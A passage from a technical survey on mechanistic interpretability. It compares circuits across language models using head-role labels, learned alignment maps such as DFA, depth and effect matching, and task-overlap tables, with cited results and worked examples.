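The step ratios don't show this difference because they use absolute values. Suppose name-mover heads contribute 1.5 to the logit difference, copy-suppression heads contribute 0.5 and the remaining heads 0.5. The ratio is 2.0/2.5, or 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 if the copy-suppression heads contributed -0.5. Requiring ablation to lower the logit difference is also a problem, because it would exclude the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small.

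Reporting the sign of each effect solves both problems. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) does this for heads that carry information about a task from the examples in a prompt. It divides them into writers, which support the answer, and cancellers, which suppress it. It assigns these roles by changing the rule in the examples, then keeps them fixed while ablating the heads on 500 new prompts, so the researcher can't relabel a head to fit the result.

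A head may also have several roles. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* found that head 12.8 in OLMo 1B was both a name-mover candidate and part of the model's induction circuit. Giving such a head only one role would make the role graph depend on which test the researcher ran first, so it is better to keep all of its scores and use path patching to divide its effect among the components it feeds.

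The role labels assigned to heads can vary even when the tests stay the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues assigned roles from attention statistics and found that 77% to 87% of heads kept the same label when the prompts changed. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7% to 35% of the labels. If about 80% of labels are stable within each model, changing the prompts alone would change two labels, on average, in a circuit of ten heads. Comparing roles therefore requires repeated runs, just as measuring overlap does.

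*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that a component's label can pass several tests and still be too specific. In one experiment, Quirke studied attention heads that Qwen2.5-7B uses to add and subtract times. Removing the top five heads harmed performance, the heads' outputs contained readable information about the task, and restoring the leading head's output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results might lead a researcher to label the leading head too specifically, as selecting the operation.

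Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in a control where both prompts required the same operation. The head therefore seems to carry general information about the prompt, not an instruction to add. None of the heads that Quirke tested in three models passed every test. This does not rule out heads that select an operation, because the transfer method detected a known signal in only one of three small models trained as a check. Still, copying a head's output into another prompt is a useful way to test a label that describes what information the head carries.

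### How broad the roles should be

Any two circuits will agree if their roles are defined broadly enough. In the invented example, merging duplicate-token and induction heads into "repeat detection", and name-mover and copy-suppression heads into "output", gives both circuits the same three roles. With no change to either model, this raises the IoU of their roles from 0.6 to 1 and the edge IoU from 0.5 to 0.75. If the effects of the merged roles are additive, the effect overlap also rises, from 75% to 100%.

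*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) uses broad categories of this kind, assigning heads in Llama, Qwen and Yi models to eight functions, including retrieval, syntax, calculation and logical reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 7% of heads had importance scores above 0.001, and the other models showed a similar concentration. This is evidence that these functions depend on a small share of heads in each family. It is much weaker evidence that the models share a mechanism, because two models could each have a few retrieval heads that work in different ways.

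If the roles are too narrow, such as a separate role for every name-mover head whose attention differs slightly, almost no two circuits will match. The researcher should define the roles before examining the target and report the comparison at two levels of detail. A circuit from an unrelated task is a useful control here too. If its role graph matches the source's IOI graph as closely as the target's does, the roles are too broad.

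### Labelling roles automatically

Testing every head by hand takes a long time, and the choice of tests can favour the expected answer. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) estimate a head's function from its weights without running the model. They measured how strongly heads in six models implement 20 predefined operations, and found relevant heads that earlier studies had overlooked. The method can also start from a head and suggest what it does, which helps find roles that the source model lacks. Weights alone do not show whether a model uses a head on a particular task, so the researcher still has to ablate the head.

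Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, used a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, to identify the roles of components in known circuits. For each component, the model proposed hypotheses, ran patching and attention experiments, and described the component's role. It then grouped components with similar descriptions. Across six published circuits, including IOI in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, its labels were often close to the human ones, but it did no better overall than a single pass over a fixed set of results.

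Agreement with published labels is an unreliable measure of success. Claude could list the heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit and their roles from memory. Its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced most of the experimental results with noise, so it did not rely only on memory. Newer models may be better at designing experiments, but they may also have been trained on more of the published answers. In a comparison between models, a labeller that knows the GPT-2 circuit could assign the same roles to components of the target model without enough evidence.

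The human labels can also be wrong. Tigges and colleagues labeled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The head might behave more consistently on IOI prompts, but the label doesn't reliably describe what it does in general.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no human labels. If two heads have the same role, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swapped the weights that determine where each head attends, and separately the weights that determine what it writes. They calculated a silhouette score, which ranges from -1 to 1 and is higher when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. The human-labeled groups scored 0.21 for IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in Pythia-160M,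 compared with -0.28 and -0.24 for random groups.

The human roles therefore capture some structure in both models, though less clearly in Pythia. The Pythia circuit has only 14 heads in seven groups, so its score could depend heavily on one or two labels. The swap test works only within a model, because separately trained models represent information in different directions of the residual stream. A researcher can still run it on each model before comparing their role graphs, and merge or divide any groups whose heads are not interchangeable.

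## Learning a correspondence between components

Researchers can match components by hand by assigning them roles, or they can learn which target components correspond to which source components without deciding beforehand what any of them do. Shao and colleagues introduced Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment (DFA) in April 2026. DFA learns to predict a circuit in the target model from the importance scores of components in the source model.

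### From source scores to a target circuit

The researcher scores every attention head and MLP block in the source model on one task, using attribution patching on nodes instead of edges. The scores form a row vector s, which DFA multiplies by an alignment matrix W with one row per source component and one column per target component. For the 1B and 3B Llama-3 models, W has 528 rows and 700 columns, or 369,600 entries. Any source component can influence any target component, so the matching doesn't have to be one to one.

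Suppose the source has two components, with scores of 1 and 0.5, and the target has three. If the rows of W are (3, 0, -2) and (0, 2, -4), the predicted target scores are

sW = 1 × (3, 0, -2) + 0.5 × (0, 2, -4) = (3, 1, -4)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns these scores into a mask with values between 0 and 1, here (0.95, 0.73, 0.02). The first target component is almost entirely in the circuit, and the third is almost entirely out. A score of 0 gives a mask value of 0.5, so W has to give a component a clearly negative score to exclude it.

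DFA then runs the target model on the corrupted prompt and replaces the output of each component j with a mixture:

m_j × (clean output) + (1 - m_j) × (corrupted output)

The corrupted output is what the component computes during this run, so it reflects the changes to earlier components. If each of the three components had a clean output of 10 and a corrupted output of 2, the mixtures would be 9.6, 7.8 and 2.1.

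Because the mask changes smoothly, gradient descent can adjust W to reduce the loss:

KL(clean predictions ‖ predictions with the mask) + λ × (average mask value)

The second term is a sparsity penalty, without which W could simply keep every component. Training never uses attribution scores from the target model.

Shao and colleagues trained a single matrix, W, to convert the source scores for several tasks at once. In their zero-shot test, they trained W on five tasks and used it to predict a circuit for the sixth. They ranked the target's components by predicted score and calculated CPR, the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

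### Results from the 1B to the 3B model

The table gives the CPR of each ranking in Llama-3 3B, with source scores from the 1B model. Both models' attribution scores came from integrated gradients with blended inputs. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are sets of school science questions.

| Ranking | IOI | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
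| DFA, zero-shot | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Direct attribution on the 3B model | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Scrambled source scores | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Permuted columns of W | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Relative depth | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Random, untrained W | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

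The last four rows are controls. Scrambling keeps the trained W but assigns the source scores to the wrong components. Permuting the columns assigns W's predictions to the wrong target components. The relative-depth control is untrained and maps each source layer to the two target layers closest in relative depth. DFA beat all four controls on every task, so for this pair its predictions depend on which source components matter and on what W has learned about the target.

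DFA's lead over direct attribution comes almost entirely from arithmetic. Direct attribution did better on both sets of science questions, and the two methods were close on IOI and multiple choice.

Training W on the test task itself gave an average of 0.38, below the zero-shot result. The two tests used very different amounts of data, so this doesn't show that unrelated tasks are better training data. For multiple choice, W was trained on 110 prompts in the same-task test and 65,170 in the zero-shot test.

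### Subtracting what a random map scores

A random W scores 0.25 because of how the benchmark calculates CPR. *MIB* (2025) measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, the last two being 50% and 100% of the model, and joins the points with straight lines. The complete model always has a faithfulness of 1. Even if every circuit up to half the model has a faithfulness of 0, the triangle under the line between the last two points has an area of ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

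If faithfulness were constant at c for circuits of up to half the model, CPR would be 0.25 + 0.75c. DFA's zero-shot average of 0.44 therefore corresponds to a constant faithfulness of about 0.25, and direct attribution's 0.38 to about 0.17. Both faithfulness values are far below the 80% or 85% that researchers usually require of a single circuit.

Direct attribution is also a weak reference for this model. On half the tasks (IOI, addition and subtraction), it scored between 0.25 and 0.28, hardly better than a random map. Better rankings clearly exist, since DFA reached 0.82 on addition when Shao and colleagues blended activations instead of inputs, while direct attribution stayed at 0.25. Scoring nodes instead of edges may be part of the problem. For IOI in Llama-3.1 8B, *MIB* reports a CMD (the distance from perfect faithfulness) of 0.19 for nodes and 0.01 for edges, both using integrated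 gradients.

Shao and colleagues summarise each pair of models by dividing DFA's best CPR by that of direct attribution. Both scores include the 0.25 that a random map gets, so this ratio makes poor transfer look better than it is. The next table gives their results for multiple choice. The last column, which is not in their paper, gives the ratio after subtracting the random map's score from both numbers, calculated from their rounded figures.

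| Source and target | DFA, best | Direct attribution | Reported recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

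The random score was 0.25 for every pair except the last, where it was 0.28. DFA's best score is the highest from several ways of training W, which also favours DFA. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B, the 0.30 came from training on multiple choice itself. The zero-shot score was 0.25, which is no recovery, and permuting the columns of W gave 0.32.

The controls did better than DFA in several other cases. With ordinary attribution patching from Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 3B, scrambled source scores reached 0.57 on multiple choice, while DFA's best score was 0.37. On IOI from Llama-3 1B to 8B, with blended activations, they reached 0.56 and DFA reached 0.43. These may be lucky shuffles, but if luck can change CPR by 0.3, some of DFA's smaller gains could be luck too. Many shuffles and several training runs per pair would show how much the scores vary. The result for 1B to 3B is more convincing because DFA won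 on all six tasks.

### Shared mechanism or usable prior

A successful W could mean that the two models share a mechanism, or only that the source scores give a good first guess about which target components matter. DFA's training makes these possibilities hard to tell apart because it adjusts W until the target model behaves correctly. Its loss has the same two parts as the loss that *MIB* describes for methods that learn a mask without a source model.

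With only one source vector, W can produce any mask. In the small example, a W with rows (3, 1, -4) and (0, 0, 0) gives the same predictions as the original, although the second source component now contributes nothing. Training and testing W on one task could therefore be little more than a mask search on the target, and W's individual entries would not show which components correspond.

Failure is hard to interpret for the same reason. A W trained on IOI from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium scored 0.22 on IOI, while direct attribution scored 1.42. Some W would have reproduced the direct ranking, but training failed to find it, so the low score is not evidence that the two models do IOI differently.

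Zero-shot transfer is better evidence, since W has to convert scores for a task it has never seen. But W could still do fairly well by learning which target components matter for almost every task, because circuits for unrelated tasks overlap heavily. Scrambled scores don't fully test this, since they may not resemble the scores for any real task. A stricter control would give W the source scores for a different task. If addition scores predicted the target's IOI circuit as well as IOI scores did, W would have learned which components matter in general and nothing specific to IOI.

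The source model must also be able to do the training tasks. Zero-shot transfer on IOI from GPT-2 small scored 0.25 in both GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, the same as a random map. But *MIB* found that GPT-2 small was at most 10% accurate on the other five tasks, so its scores on them probably contained little for W to learn from.

A more flexible map makes the problem worse. Shao and colleagues replaced W with a small neural network for the 1B and 3B Llama models. Average CPR rose from 0.38 to 0.50 when they trained and tested the map on the same task, but zero-shot CPR fell from 0.44 to 0.32. The extra flexibility seems to have helped the map fit its training tasks without capturing a correspondence that holds for other tasks.

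*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found an extreme version of this when mapping a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. The usual test swaps one variable's value between two inputs and checks that the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm. In its experiments, such maps passed the test 100% of the time on IOI, even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. DFA maps importance scores, not activations, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. Training W on scores from a source model with random weights would still be a useful check. If zero-shot transfer worked equally well, the trained source's mechanism could not be the reason.

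*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) proposes a stricter test of whether two models use the same information. The method learns a rotation of each model's activations that puts the information relevant to behaviour into a shared set of dimensions. It then swaps the values in those dimensions between the models, in both directions, and checks whether each model's output changes as expected. Grant warns that the usual one-way version, which feeds translated activations from one model into another, can succeed even when the models do the task differently. Most of the experiments use small networks trained on counting tasks. A researcher could try a similar swap on the components that W links most strongly, which would test what information they carry as well as how important they are.

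Both models in each of Shao and colleagues' pairs come from the same family, and the Llama models are especially closely related. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) announcement, the company made its 1B and 3B models by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B, then training what remained to match the outputs of the 8B and 70B models. The component counts in the DFA study exactly match the layers and heads of these models. The best transfer result is therefore between two models pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, and may be weak evidence about transfer between models trained separately.

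For now, the zero-shot results support using W as a prior for the 1B and 3B Llama models, for example to choose which components to patch first. This saves compute only if W is reused. Training W for the IOI test took 55,280 prompts, each of which requires running the target model. Direct attribution with 1,000 prompts and five integration steps needs about 5,000 forward and backward passes, so one pass through the training prompts takes roughly as much compute as direct attribution on 11 tasks.

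### Matching heads by effect or depth

A researcher can also match heads by comparing a simple property of each one, without training a map. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) matched heads in a small Llama-3 model to heads in a larger one by ablation impact, the change in the model's accuracy when a head's output is replaced with its average. They paired the heads with the most similar impact, then trained the smaller model to make its heads behave like the heads they were paired with.

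The heads were not very similar before this training. Wadhwa and colleagues compared heads in the 1B and 8B models on a task of tracking objects in boxes. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 whether two components represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. Matched heads averaged 0.37, and unmatched heads 0.30 to 0.35. The matched heads' patching scores had a rank correlation of 0.18. Training raised the matched heads' CKA to 0.71 and the correlation to 0.55, so most of the final agreement came from the training.

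A 3B model trained with matched heads reached 82% accuracy, compared with 77% when Wadhwa and colleagues trained the same heads without matching and 63% when they matched heads at random. The matching was therefore useful, but effect size alone can't establish that two heads correspond. If removing a name-mover head from one model and an S-inhibition head from another lowered accuracy by five points each, this method could pair them despite their different roles.

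Comparing depth is simpler still. Dividing a head's layer number by that of the last layer gives a relative depth d between 0 and 1. For the k highest-scoring heads in each circuit, paired up, the alignment score is

1 - (1/k) Σ |d_A - d_B|

The score works for models with different numbers of layers, but it can be high by chance. If heads are spread evenly over depth, random pairs average 0.67. Sorting both lists by depth before pairing them raises the average for two random sets of ten heads to about 0.86. Even a score well above this baseline shows only that the circuits occupy similar depths, and heads at similar depths can do very different things. In the DFA experiments, mapping components by relative depth did no better than a random W on any of the six tasks.

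### Learning shared features

Another approach replaces both models' components with one shared set of learned features. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues) does this for pairs of large vision models with a method called Universal Circuits. The method extends cross-layer transcoders from one model to two. These transcoders rewrite a model's internal computation as sparse features that can act across several layers. The shared features are trained to be sparse and to preserve each model's output.

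The researchers then found a circuit of these features for each image class in each model. The features that appeared in both circuits, typically a few hundred per pair of models, retained 89% to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other shared features appeared in only one model's circuit, so two models can represent the same concept but rely on it to different degrees. The researchers also transferred the ability to recognise a class from one model to the other without any gradient training in the receiving model. This is stronger evidence of a usable correspondence than similar importance scores, because the transfer works only if the transferred components function in the receiving model.

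Joint training may also affect which features appear. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an earlier study of vision models, found that training one set of features on several models recovered many of the concepts found in each model separately, along with shared features that did not seem to emerge when each model had its own set. These shared features could be real similarities that separate training misses, or a result of requiring one set of features to describe every model. Applying the method to one trained and one untrained model would show how much apparent sharing joint training can produce by itself.

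## Comparing patterns of overlap across model families

Role graphs and learned maps both link components in one model to components in another. A researcher can avoid this step by measuring overlap only within each model. The researcher finds circuits for several tasks in both models, calculates the IoU of each pair of circuits from the same model, and checks whether the same pairs of tasks overlap most in both models. The arbitrary numbering of heads doesn't affect the IoUs, because each one compares circuits from a single model.

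### Two overlap tables

Suppose a researcher finds circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Colored Objects. In Colored Objects, the model reads a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and gives the colour of one item. The IoUs below are invented, and each model's column is its overlap table.

| Pair of tasks | IoU in model A | Rank in A | IoU in model B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
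| IOI, Colored Objects | 0.40 | 1 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Colored Objects, Greater-Than | 0.15 | 2 | 0.05 | 3 |
| IOI, Greater-Than | 0.12 | 3 | 0.08 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 - 6Σd²/(n(n² - 1)), where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The differences are 0, -1 and 1, so the correlation is 1 - 12/24, or 0.5. The ranks don't reflect that model B's IoUs are all lower, which could come from noisier scores.

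Three tasks are too few for a reliable comparison. Their three pairs can be ranked in only six orders, and half of these give a correlation of at least 0.5. Ten tasks give 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each task appears in nine of them, so an unusually large circuit for one task could affect all nine IoUs. A suitable significance test shuffles the task names in one model's table, which keeps each task's values together, and recalculates the correlation. Five tasks allow 120 shuffles, and ten allow about 3.6 million.

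### IOI and Colored Objects in older and newer models

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used path patching to trace the circuits for IOI and Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, an intersection over union of 0.78. Both circuits detect a repeated word, use it to direct attention, and copy a name or a colour to the output. The Greater-Than circuit overlapped much less with these two. Of its 18 components, three were also in the IOI circuit and four were in the Colored Objects circuit.

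An intervention supported the idea that the two tasks use the same machinery. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of Colored Objects prompts right. Merullo and colleagues raised its accuracy to 93.7% by forcing four heads from the IOI circuit to attend to the wrong colours. Three of these were S-inhibition heads, and the fourth was a head that lowers the wrong name's score.

In larger GPT-2 models, the comparison covered only the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output for each of the two tasks. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. The overlap in GPT-2 Large is far above chance, since two random lists of ten from its 720 heads would share about 0.14 heads on average. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, they would share about 0.08.

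GPT-2 XL's top ten heads for the two tasks don't overlap, but this doesn't show that larger models stop reusing components. The top-ten lists leave out the earlier stages of both circuits and cover a smaller share of a larger model. Four of the top ten IOI heads also copied words on Colored Objects, although none was in the top ten for that task. The 78% overlap for GPT-2 Medium included all stages, so it isn't comparable with the top-ten results.

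Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used a single method on newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. For each task, they ranked edges with EAP-IG on 500 examples and kept the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. The median edge IoU between circuits for different tasks was 0.11. The circuits for IOI, Colored Objects and Entity Tracking (recalling which object is in a box) had an average IoU of 0.27 with one another.

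IOI and Colored Objects therefore stand out again, in different models and with a different search method. But Hanna and colleagues averaged each IoU across the five models, which hides how consistent the pattern is. An average of 0.27 could come from 0.27 in every model, or from 0.60 in two models and 0.05 in the other three. The models also differed in ability, with Entity Tracking accuracy ranging from 42% in OLMo to 99% in Qwen. Comparing families requires a separate table for each model.

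### Patterns that come from circuit size

If a task's circuit is large in every model, circuit size alone can make the overlap tables look alike. In the five-family study, the average circuit contained 0.71% of the model's edges for subject–verb agreement and 3.00% for Colored Objects. With circuits of these sizes, the IoU could not exceed 0.71/3.00, or 0.24. A low IoU for this pair could therefore recur in every family regardless of which edges the models used. Subtracting the IoU expected from random circuits of the same sizes removes some of this effect. The researcher can also repeat the comparison with the same number of edges for every task.

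IoM avoids this limit, but it can rank the models differently. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied how four models detect mistakes in simple word problems. The mistake was either in the sum, such as "5 + 8 = 16", or in the final answer after a correct sum. They used a version of EAP that scores each edge separately at each token position, so an edge counted as shared only if both circuits used it at the same position. They found a circuit for each of eight prompt templates, with a faithfulness of 99% to 101%, then kept the edges that recurred across templates. The table compares the circuits for the two kinds of mistake.

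| Model | Edges in both circuits | Edges in either circuit | IoU | IoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 49 | 249 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 20 | 66 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83 | 141 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 235 | 340 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The paper reports an IoU of 0.80 for Phi-3-Mini, but the edge counts give 0.69. Either value is the highest of the four models. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has the highest IoM because nearly all 53 edges in its smaller circuit are also in its larger one, which has 245. This difference in size lowers its IoU, which makes its circuits for the two mistakes seem very different. Llama has the lowest IoM but the second-highest IoU.

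Some of the difference in size comes from the thresholds Bertolazzi and colleagues chose. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, an edge had to recur in five of the eight templates for mistakes in the sum, but in all eight for mistakes in the final answer. In Phi-3-Mini, the thresholds were seven and six, respectively. They were chosen to balance size against faithfulness in each model, which is reasonable for studying one circuit but makes the IoUs hard to compare between models.

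### Noise and the choice of method

The pattern can also change when the model stays the same. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* examined how five models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families rate text from 1 to 5. The five tasks were judging grammar, whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), how similar two sentences are, the quality of a response, and the sentiment of a review. The researchers ranked edges with a version of EAP that also scores connections between token positions. They repeated this in two of the models, replacing ordinary gradients with the rules from relevance patching. The table gives node IoUs for Gemma-3-12B, using the top 200 edges.

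| Pair of rating tasks | Ordinary gradients | Relevance rules |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, entailment | 0.610 | 0.615 |
| Entailment, similarity | 0.623 | 0.650 |
| Grammar, response quality | 0.488 | 0.656 |

The pair of tasks with the least overlap under one method has the most under the other. The rank correlation between the columns is -0.5, even though both cover the same model and tasks. The values in the second column are close together, so their order may be partly noise. Even so, a researcher who used ordinary gradients on one family and relevance rules on another could wrongly conclude that the two families reuse components differently. The methods disagreed even more on edges, where IoUs across six pairs of tasks were 0.16 to 0.42 with ordinary gradients and 0.52 to 0.57 with relevance rules.

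Some models have less repeatable circuits than others. The researchers split each task's prompts in half, found a circuit from each half, and compared the top 100 edges. The average IoU between halves ranged from 0.44 to 0.76 across tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.29 to 0.59 in Gemma-3-27B. Qwen2.5-7B also had the highest edge overlap between different tasks. The researchers suggest that larger models have several equivalent routes for the same judgment, so the top edges vary with the prompts. Noisier attribution scores could produce the same result.

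The correlation between two models' tables needs a baseline from repeated runs. If each model's table has a correlation of 0.7 with a second table made from the same model on new prompts, the tables of two models with identical true patterns of overlap would also have a correlation of only about 0.7.

Similar prompts can also increase overlap. All five tasks used the same rating format, and the circuits were sensitive to parts of it. Rewording the instruction changed a circuit about as much as resampling the prompts. Renaming labels as well, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:", lowered the edge IoU with the original circuit by a further 10 to 25 percentage points in most cases. Some of the overlap between tasks may therefore come from the shared format, and could appear in any model given the same prompts.

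### Depth profiles

A depth profile gives the share of a circuit in each tenth of the layers, which makes models with different numbers of layers comparable. These invented profiles are for the same task in two models:

| Tenth of the layers | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
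| Model B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 10% |

Adding up the smaller value in each column gives an overlap of 85%. This is only 5 percentage points more than the overlap model A would have with a circuit spread evenly over all the layers. Profiles for unrelated tasks are a better baseline than an even spread, because many circuits are concentrated at similar depths.

Dividing layers into tenths can also distort the profile of a small model. In a 12-layer model, two of the tenths contain two layers each and the other eight contain one each. A circuit spread evenly across the layers would then have about 17% of its components in each of those two tenths and about 8% in each of the others.

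Researchers can also measure the overlap between tasks at each depth. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* compared the circuit for rating sentence similarity with those for other rating tasks in ten depth bins. In all the models, the overlap rose above a random baseline by the middle layers and stayed above it to the end. The researchers also asked for a yes-or-no verdict on similarity instead of a rating. In the final layers, the circuits for the two versions of the similarity task overlapped less than the circuits for different tasks with the same answer format. This suggests that the late layers are more specific to the answer format than to what the model is judging.

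Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared the depth of the circuits for error detection and arithmetic. In all four models, most of the edges that calculate a sum were in the higher layers, while error detection relied mainly on middle layers. The prompts may explain part of this difference. The arithmetic prompt ends at the equals sign, so the model has to produce the answer at that token, in its last layers. In error detection, the model compares the numbers at an earlier token and can use the result later in the prompt.

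Two other experiments suggest that the prompts are not the whole explanation. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct sum from the residual stream. The probes worked well only in the higher layers, except in Phi-3-Mini, where they had some success in the middle layers. The researchers then took Qwen-2.5-1.5B's layer 22 activations at the sum and added them to the residual stream in layer 1, one token later. This raised accuracy on problems with the same wrong number in both places by about 81 percentage points. The model had evidently calculated the right answer too late to use it for checking.

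### The mix of heads and MLP blocks

Composition can also be compared without matching, but the raw share of MLP blocks depends on the architecture. Suppose two circuits each have 50 nodes, of which ten are MLP blocks in model A (20%) and five in model B (10%). If model A has 12 heads per layer, MLP blocks make up 1/13 of all its nodes, or 7.7%. If model B has 32 heads per layer, they make up 1/33, or 3.0%. MLP blocks are then 2.6 times as common in A's circuit as in the whole of model A, and 3.3 times as common in B's circuit as in the whole of model B, so they are more overrepresented in B's circuit even though their raw share is higher in A's.

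MLP blocks can also produce an overlap pattern even when circuits share no heads. Suppose every circuit in a model includes all 30 of its MLP blocks, but no two circuits share a head. The IOI and Colored Objects circuits have 10 heads each, and the Greater-Than circuit has 40. The IoU is 30/50, or 0.6, for IOI and Colored Objects, and 30/80, or 0.375, for the other two pairs. A second model with circuits of the same sizes would have the same IoU table. Counting only heads would reduce every IoU to 0.

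In the five-family study, every circuit included every MLP block, and most of the edges common to all tasks joined one MLP block to another. These edges ran through the full depth of the models, so they were not just an early stage that processes words. When Hanna and colleagues removed this shared network, the median edge IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10 and the same pairs of tasks still overlapped most, so the MLP blocks alone did not create that pattern.

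The rating study is more vulnerable to this problem. Its researchers found a core in each model shared by the rating and classification circuits for grammar, entailment and similarity. Across the five models, the cores they tested had 30 components in total, 26 of them MLP blocks. Circuits for checking factual claims, using the top 200 edges, also contained 78% to 92% of the core in Gemma-3-12B and 49% to 64% in Qwen2.5-7B, while random sets of the same size would contain about 5%. Much of what the rating circuits share is therefore not specific to rating, so an overlap table needs control tasks too.

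### Similar patterns, different mechanisms

An overlap table shows whether a model reuses components, but not what they do. Two models could have identical overlap tables even if one detects repeated words with duplicate-token heads in both IOI and Colored Objects and the other uses induction heads in both.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* shows that models with a shared pattern of overlap can respond very differently to the same intervention. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B all had a shared core. The researchers took the core's activations from a prompt that the model rated highly and inserted them into a classification prompt that would normally get a negative answer. On entailment, this changed the answer to the positive label on 99.1% of prompts in Qwen2.5-7B but only 4.0% in Qwen2.5-14B and 3.7% in Gemma-3-12B. The researchers think the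 later layers differ in whether they use the inserted signal, although the core could also carry different information in each model.

Removing the core also affected the two models differently. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on questions about clinical knowledge fell from 79% to 18% after removing the core, but only to 56% after removing random components of the same number and type. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 78% to 48% after removing the core and to 20% after removing random components. The core therefore seems more important for general knowledge in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen2.5-7B.

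A table of cross-task faithfulness adds evidence about function and still needs no matching between models. In the five-family study, the circuit for naming a word's category was closest by edge overlap to those for IOI, Colored Objects and Entity Tracking, but cross-task faithfulness grouped it with the circuits for grammar and word forms. A researcher can calculate the rank correlation between two models from the faithfulness scores in the same way as from IoUs, keeping both directions for each pair of tasks.

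A reliable difference between two overlap tables is more informative than a similarity. If every component in one model had exactly one counterpart in the other, and the circuits corresponded, their tables would be identical. A difference larger than the variation between repeated runs therefore rules out this one-to-one match, provided the search is equally accurate on both models. The circuits could still contain components with the same roles, because a larger model may have several copying heads and use different ones for different tasks, as GPT-2 XL seems to do.
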